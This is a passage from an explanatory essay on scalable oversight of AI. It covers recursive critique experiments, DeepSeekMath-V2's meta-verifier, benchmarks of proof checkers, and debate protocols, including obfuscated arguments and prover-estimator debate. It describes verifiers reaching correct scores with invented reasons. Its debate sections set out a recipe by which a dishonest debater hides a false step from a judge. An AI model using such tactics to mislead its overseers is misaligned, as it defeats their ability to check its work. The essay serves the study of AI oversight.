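Accuracy rose at every level, but voting would have produced much of the gain. In mathematics, a vote among five answers raises accuracy from 66 to 82 percent. Averaged over the five tests, a critique of critiques beat a vote among three critiques by only 1.6 percentage points.

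On average, a single critique was as accurate as a vote of five answers but needed only three pieces of work, so comparing two worked solutions seems more useful than counting answers. Wen and colleagues tried a third-order critique on mathematics and English, and it beat the best equal-effort vote by about two or three questions.

The naive vote is too weak to be a useful comparison. With two answers, it keeps the answer if both match and picks one at random if they differ, so on average it is as accurate as a single answer.

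People also became more confident at higher levels and often worked faster. On the Chinese reading test, the average time fell from 18 minutes for an answer to 10 for a critique of critiques. In mathematics it rose slightly, from 14.6 to 15.5 minutes.

These results don't directly measure whether people could recognize a sound critique, because participants were choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question and saw more solutions at each level. A participant could ignore the critiques and work out the answer using a step from one of the solutions. Beating an equal-effort vote shows that people did more than count answers, but not that they judged the critiques correctly. A better comparison would give some people two solutions and two critiques, and others four solutions and no critiques. To measure a confirmation rate and a false acceptance rate, the experimenters would also have to ask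 participants whether particular critiques were right.

### When people judged an AI's work

The proposal is meant for AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. Wen and colleagues therefore chose harder mathematics and English questions, had two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 write the answers and lower-level critiques, and had people judge the result.

| Test and model | People alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third-order critique |
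|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People were far more accurate with the AI's work than without it, but in three of the four cases they did worse with a third-order critique than with a critique of critiques. The percentages are consistent with tests of 64 questions, so the fall from 70.3 to 65.6 percent would be three questions, and the rise in the last row would be five. Over all four rows, people would have got 165 questions right with a critique of critiques and 164 with a third-order critique, so there is no sign that the extra level helped or hurt.

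A supervisor also needs to do better than the AI whose work they review. People writing critiques beat the AI's answers by about 5 points on average. At the third order, they beat the AI's critiques of critiques by about 2 points. The table has no equal-effort votes, so some of this advantage may come from combining a person's knowledge with the AI's.

Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. These questions couldn't show any variation, but excluding them also removed the most dangerous kind of mistake, one that the model makes every time. Two attempts at the remaining questions will often disagree, which gives the judge a sign of error that it wouldn't have if the model were consistently mistaken.

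### When AI judged AI

Without people, the method mostly failed. Across a range of models and tests, critiques at every level were generally no more accurate than the original answers. Qwen2.5-14B improved slightly on hard mathematics questions, from 31.7 percent for answers to 35.9 percent for third-order critiques. But Wen and colleagues had chosen questions where the model's first answers were mostly wrong, and later attempts at such questions would tend to score higher even if critiquing didn't help.

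A breakdown of what each model had read comes closer to measuring recognition.

| What the model read | Qwen2.5-14B: critique, then second and third order | Gemma 2 9B: critique, then second and third order |
|---|---|---|
| Two right | 98%, 97%, 99% | 64%, 90%, 93% |
| One right, one wrong | 56%, 56%, 52% | 42%, 47%, 51% |
| Two wrong | 1%, 2%, 1% | 14%, 5%, 3% |

When the two pieces of work disagreed, picking one at random would have been right half the time. Qwen barely beat that and didn't improve at higher levels. When both were wrong, it almost always gave a wrong answer. These 2024 models are well out of date, but the same breakdown for people or current models would be more informative than overall accuracy.

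### Checking the checker in DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek has used a similar idea to train a model, but with only one extra level. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could judge proofs written in ordinary language, which a program like Lean can't check directly. This model, called the verifier, writes a report of a proof's faults and gives the proof a score of 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed).

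Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned a higher reward the closer its scores came to theirs:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This rewards a verifier for matching the expert's score, even if its reasons are wrong. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its last step, so the expert gives it 0. A verifier that misses the gap but invents an algebra mistake on the first page also gives it 0 and earns the full reward.

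DeepSeek's solution was meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the faults in the report are real and justify the score. The training had three further steps:

1. Experts scored the verifier's reports 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores.
3. DeepSeek trained the verifier again, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's score.

The invented algebra mistake now earns nothing, because the meta-verifier's score of 0 cancels the reward for the correct verdict.

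The average quality of the reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. But the verifier was trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier, so the increase could partly reflect reports that score higher without being better. Ratings by experts who had no part in the training would be much stronger evidence.

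The meta-verifier also has an easier job than a full reviewer because it can catch only the faults a report invents, not those it misses. Under its instructions, it must accept the fault analysis in any report that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors.

Shao and colleagues try to catch missed faults by running the verifier many times. In the last two rounds of training, this system labelled new proofs without human help. A proof got full marks if no run found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements. But if the verifier can't detect a flaw at all, running it more times won't help, and later versions would be trained to treat proofs with that flaw as correct.

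### Is it easier to check a reported fault?

Shao and colleagues say that reviewing reported faults is easier than finding them, but they don't measure the difference. Later work measures it, with varying success.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to check other models' reports on university-level proofs, giving it experts' notes on each proof. Its assessments agreed with the experts' 96.7 percent of the time. When the same model had to judge the proofs itself, it rejected only 39 percent of the invalid ones, and only 32 percent for the right reasons. This gap is weak evidence that critiques are easier to check than proofs, because comparing a report with an answer key is much easier than deciding whether a fault is real.

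In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on research-level mathematics without giving it an answer key. The model ranked a valid proof above an invalid one about 68 percent of the time. It ranked an objection that identified a serious flaw above one that was mistaken or trivial about 90 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 percent on either task.

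The two figures cover different material, and some of the objections may have been easy to dismiss. A fairer test compares verdicts on the same proofs with and without dividing the work. Nie and colleagues had a model list possible errors in each proof, then had the same model check each possible error separately. They compared this with having the model judge the whole proof 16 times. When each method could wrongly reject at most 5 percent of the valid proofs, repeated judging caught 36 percent of the invalid ones, and checking possible errors separately caught 58 percent. Separate checking also did better when both methods used the same amount of computing.

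This is good evidence that an AI judge can check a named flaw more easily than a whole proof. It supports the original assumption that pointing out a flaw makes it easier to check, because a judge given a critique has to decide whether the reported flaw is real. It doesn't show that a critique of that decision would be even easier to check.

Checking a verifier's reasons also helps more when the verifier is often right by accident. Kong and colleagues found that models' detection of invalid proofs fell by 12 points on average when their reasons also had to be right. But in computer chip design, *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that 94 percent of correct detections named the real defect. AI judges in that study also rated explanations from their own model family more favourably, by up to 9 points. This bias is a reason for caution about DeepSeek's final verifier, which can do both the checking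 and the meta-checking.

Rewarding good reasons may also improve verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. The one trained on both caught 72 percent of invalid proofs, compared with 67 percent for the other, and accepted about as many valid ones. This result is based on experts' verdicts, unlike DeepSeek's quality score. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a handful of proofs at most.

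### When every level needs the same knowledge

The main objection to adding levels of critique is that the judge may lack the same piece of knowledge at each level. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that detecting some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as producing the correct answer. Such claims can appear both in a critique and in a critique of that critique.

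Suppose a critic tells the city official, who has never studied statistics, that the tutoring analysis ignores clustering. A second critic replies that this doesn't matter because the trial had 1,000 pupils. A third answers that adding more pupils from the same schools wouldn't solve the problem. The third critic is right, but the official can't tell, because she would need to understand clustering to judge any of the three statements.

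If each new critique only denies the one before, the judge has to answer the same question at every level. If she has a 60 percent chance of answering it correctly at the first level, she may feel better informed after ten more, but her chance is still 60 percent.

AI reviewers can fail in a similar way. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents reviewed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw would have let attackers decode messages by watching how the software reacted to altered ones. Every agent endorsed the claim, including those assigned to refute it, but a single test of the software showed that the flaw didn't exist.

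Reviewers can also share a mistake because they all start from the same account of the problem. Elasky and colleagues looked at grid puzzles where a judge had accepted a wrong answer. In 89 to 100 percent of these cases, the judge had adopted the rule proposed in the answer and checked the work against it without properly testing the rule itself. Critics who endorsed wrong answers did the same in 85 to 100 percent of cases. Another reviewer who starts from that rule is likely to repeat the mistake.

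Extra checking can also favour whatever is easiest to check. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by three AI systems and had a panel of AI models try to refute each reported problem. Problems that depended on a judgement about what a note should be like survived at only a fifth to a seventh of the rate of the most successful category. At least part of this gap came from the panel's standard of proof, so some rejected problems may have been real. The panel made the final list of problems more reliable, but it didn't make matters of judgement easier to settle.

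### How a reply can narrow the dispute

A critique of a critique usually gives a reason, which may be easier to check than the original claim. In the dispute over OpenAI's quantum formula, for example, a judge had to understand the proof to assess the objection, but could check the reply about the missing bar just by looking at the printed page.

The official could benefit in the same way if both critics agree that the verdict depends on the intraclass correlation and disagree only about its value. She can then ask a colleague to calculate it from the test scores. She doesn't need to understand clustering, because neither critic disputes how the value determines the verdict.

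This works only if the critics agree on what would settle the matter and the judge can check it. Wen and colleagues' method requires neither. They liken it to following one branch of a problem downwards instead of solving every part, which suggests that the dispute narrows. But they also suggest that higher levels help by moving people's attention from details to "more abstract evaluation principles", which a novice may not know. In their experiments, each judge could also reopen the whole question. Some forms of debate instead make the speakers break a dispute into ever smaller claims.

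A dispute can narrow to one question and still be too hard for an outsider to judge. For example, the dispute over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture came down to whether certain copies of an object count as the same.

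## What if the flaw is in no single place, or cannot be put into words?

A critic can only point out a flaw it can locate and describe. OpenAI acknowledges in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of its work on CriticGPT, that real mistakes are sometimes spread across many parts of an answer. Its research dealt only with errors that a critic can point out in one place.

### Twenty slightly optimistic assumptions

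Suppose an AI system forecasts that a new tram line will earn $18 million a year. It gets this figure by multiplying twenty estimates, such as the number of people who live near a stop, the share of them who commute, and the share of commuters who would stop driving. Each estimate is 3 percent too high, but nobody could call any of them wrong, because the evidence for each leaves a margin of 5 percent either way. Together they make the forecast about 81 percent too high, since 1.03 to the power of 20 is about 1.81, and the line will earn only about $10 million a year. If each error had been randomly high or low, most would have cancelled out, and the forecast would typically have been off by about 13 percent.

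A critic who challenges these estimates one at a time won't convince the judge that the forecast is badly wrong. The judge can check each estimate, agree that it is a little high, and correctly conclude that fixing it would lower the forecast by only 3 percent. She could dismiss all twenty critiques as too small to matter and accept a forecast that is nearly double what it should be.

Instead, the critic has to object to the pattern that all twenty estimates are above the middle of their range. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, this would happen about one time in a million. The judge can check the objection with twenty comparisons, but she needs a middle value for each estimate. If she gets these from the critic, she has to trust the critic on all twenty. A critic who made each middle value 3 percent too low could make an honest forecast look just as biased.

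This works because the forecast has a list of inputs the critic can add up. A report that describes every piece of evidence a little too favourably has no such list, so a judge shown any one sentence may reasonably think it is fine.

### One false step that nobody can find

A flaw can also be in one place that no one can find. Barnes and Christiano described this in *Debate update* (2020) as the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is long, and almost all of its steps are right. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

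Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime anyway. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. She chooses the split so that the factor is equally likely to be in either range.

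Bob knows that one of her claims is false, but he has to choose which one to attack. Whichever he chooses, Alice splits that range the same way. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always tell which count was wrong, because the theory assumes he has unlimited computing power. Here he would have to choose correctly about a thousand times in a row. That would amount to finding the factor, which no known method can do in a practical amount of time.

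If Bob named the factor, the judge could confirm it with a single division, but nobody can point it out. The judge confirms close to 100 percent of the flaws that are named, but the critic almost never names one, so a better judge wouldn't help.

Bob can still present the proof that the number isn't prime. But Alice can reply that his proof must contain a mistake she can't locate, which is what he says about her argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would fool anyone here, because the two arguments look so different. A judge could see that searching for a mistake in Bob's proof is much easier than searching for a huge prime factor. Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases where the honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

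A debater can build such an argument by following a recipe. To defend a false conclusion F, she picks a statement A that has a 50 percent chance of being true and that nobody in the debate can settle. She then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can then split each claim in a similar way. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and her opponent can only guess which.

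### Physics debates between people

Barnes and Christiano found the problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They recruited judges online, accepting only people who passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges were careful people who knew less physics than the debaters.

The researchers kept changing the rules to stop dishonest tactics. When debaters gave evasive answers, the researchers required them to state explicit claims. When debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the researchers let opponents question a debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. But the researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they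 had studied, including those about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

Honest arguments could look much the same. The researchers wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of it written. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 30, picked at random. If one step is false, she has a 97 percent chance of missing it. If every step is true, she will find nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule, a clean check therefore raises the odds that the argument is sound by only about 3 percent. A clean check would be much more informative if the argument could still hold with a few false steps. If it failed only when at least a tenth of its steps were false, checking 30 steps of a failed argument would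 turn up at least one false step at least 96 percent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can confirm an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe that people can't justify many important decisions with either kind of argument.

Their experiments are fairly weak evidence of how serious the problem is. They reported no success rates, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". A better physicist might have found the flaws that the debaters missed. Later experiments don't settle the matter either. Irving, who helped to invent debate, thinks they have been too underpowered to detect the problem. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, for example, nobody had trained the models to mislead, so they were unlikely to construct such arguments.

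*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the critic, Bob, test whether the speaker, Alice, could know what she claims. For example, Bob could give Alice the product of two large primes he chose and ask which of two ranges contains the smaller prime. He can set this test because he already knows the answer. If Alice can't tell, she probably had no good reason to say that the ranges in her own argument were empty. This works for some kinds of problems but not others.

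### Estimating probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the claims are to be true, separately and together.
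3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

In the final round, the scoring rule is

Alice's reward = direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. The verdict is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. Bob's reward is Alice's with the opposite sign. In earlier rounds, a similar rule penalizes Bob if his probabilities for the parts don't fit his probability for the whole. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

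Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob says so and gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average reward is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". Alice therefore can't expect to gain by hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it herself.

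But suppose all ten claims are true and the answer is right. Bob can still insist exactly one is false and give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice can pick any claim, say that 90 percent is too low, and gain 0.1. Bob has turned a right answer into a wrong one while being only 10 points off on each claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the honest argument to be stable. They call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each claim comes out wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion comes out wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

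For example, suppose a conclusion depends on 40 claims that all have to be true. Bob can overturn it by saying that exactly one is false, which means giving each claim only a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong. So ρ is 40. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies of a drug show it to be effective, and 40 out of 60 do. To remove the majority, Bob has to reject 10 of the 40, which means giving each a 25 percent chance of being wrong. So ρ is 4, and Alice can catch an error of 25 percentage points much more easily than one of 2.5.

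The number of debates needed for a useful training signal also grows with ρ, roughly in proportion to ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about a thousand debates if ρ is 4 and about a hundred million if ρ is 40.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that Alice can guarantee herself a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every claim in it. The second is that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to little more than she earns from the questions she answers correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice to do this, but not vastly more. The limit holds even if her arguments are unstable, so the method doesn't reward her for hiding flaws. Under these conditions, she does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

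The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training would find it. It constructs the strategy using a calculation that needs the right answers in advance. The results are also averages over many questions, so they don't guarantee the right verdict on any particular one.

The main drawback is that the method rejects true answers when all the arguments for them are unstable. Many mathematical proofs are unstable, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and keep this form of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. It is still unclear whether most important questions have stable arguments.

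The method therefore leaves much of the original problem unsolved, since Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

The paper's original definition of stability was slightly wrong, which made the main theorem wrong too. Three of the paper's current authors found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

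### When a model detects a flaw but doesn't name it

In Barnes and Christiano's example, Bob at least has a proof that the answer is wrong. A model may instead detect that an answer is probably flawed without being able to name the flaw. Saunders and colleagues sometimes saw this when their summarizing model judged bad summaries, and they called the difference between detecting a flaw and naming it the discriminator-critique gap. The discriminator is the model estimating how likely an answer is to have a flaw, without giving a reason.

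To measure the gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways:

- **By discriminator:** take the answer that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
- **By critique:** have the model write a critique of each answer, have someone judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and take the answer with the less serious valid critique.

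The gap is how much better the answers chosen by the discriminator are than those chosen using the critiques. Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is better. If the discriminator picks the better answer in 70 pairs, and choosing by the critiques gives the better answer in 62, the gap is 8 percentage points. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the discriminator can't do well just by noticing which questions are hard.

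The gap was positive for summaries and for the logic puzzle with nine letters, and negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions, where choosing by critique worked better. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models, so there was no sign that larger models would close it.

Saunders and colleagues think the outside check causes the negative gap, which oddly suggests that a model can explain flaws it can't detect. Suppose one of two sums has a wrong digit and the model isn't sure which. It has to critique both, so it guesses a wrong digit in each. A program then checks the guesses. It always rejects the critique of the correct sum, and if the other guess is right, it accepts that one and so identifies the wrong sum. The discriminator has to judge the sums without this check. A judge who can check critiques reliably can therefore benefit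 even from a critic's guesses.

The positive gap for the logic puzzle reflects only the critic's failure, because a program checked those critiques too and could determine with certainty whether a clause failed. The model could to some extent distinguish good solutions from bad ones, but it often couldn't identify a clause that failed.

The gap for summaries is harder to interpret. People judged those critiques, so part of the gap could come from people rejecting sound ones. The discriminator may also have used clues that aren't flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might have learned to associate a particular contractor's writing style with flawed summaries. In that case, it would be predicting flaws from the style without having found a specific flaw that a critique could point out.

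A positive gap therefore shows that the discriminator has useful information that the critiques don't convey, though that information may not be about a particular flaw.

People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, but they still didn't seem to do as well as the discriminator. In another test, the model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. It wrote many critiques of each and used its rating of the most helpful one to decide. This method improved with more critiques, but its performance seemed to level off below the discriminator's. Saunders and colleagues warn that the ratings may have favoured trivial complaints over serious ones.

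### Newer models

Those measurements date from 2022. Studies of newer models usually make a related but simpler comparison between how often a model rejects flawed answers and how often it names the actual flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, for example, o3-mini's two rates on science questions differed by 34 points.

Part of that difference came from its tendency to reject correct solutions too. Suppose it identified the flaw in 62 percent of the flawed solutions and rejected 40 percent of the rest without detecting a flaw. It would then have rejected 77 percent of the flawed solutions, but it actually rejected 96 percent. The other 19 percentage points could be solutions whose flaws it detected but couldn't name.

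The difference varies between tasks, as it did in 2022. It was smaller in Kong and colleagues' tests on university-level proofs and in *RTLReviewBench*'s tests on chip design.

Some tests can't distinguish a critic that finds the real flaw from one that only reaches the right verdict. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an older collection, CriticBench, for treating a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer is correct, so a critic that invents a flaw in a bad answer gets full marks. Training can also treat detecting and explaining a flaw as separate skills. In an example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a model detects an error after the first stage of training but gives a useful suggestion for correcting it only after the second.

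### Knowledge that a model can't explain

Some knowledge may be hard to turn into a critique, even for a very capable model. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what people or models know through step-by-step reasoning from what they have learned by seeing many examples. An experienced physicist may correctly sense that one way of setting up a problem will get messy, yet have no argument that would convince a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 percent sure of many more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

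Saunders and colleagues concede that critiques don't help with flaws that a model can't put into words, and they say this may be a core difficulty of making AI systems safe. They cite Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who in 2021 described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is information that a model has but doesn't report. Getting a model to reveal information about such flaws is part of this problem.

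A developer could show the judge the discriminator's estimate that an answer has a flaw, such as 95 percent, instead of a critique. But the judge would have to take that estimate on trust, and the discriminator's track record, like a critic's, covers only flaws that somebody could recognize.

The discriminator may also have been trained on the judgements of people who missed flaws, and Saunders and colleagues warn that it could then come to prefer misleading answers. If so, it would underestimate the chance of a flaw in the answers that the judge most needs a warning about.
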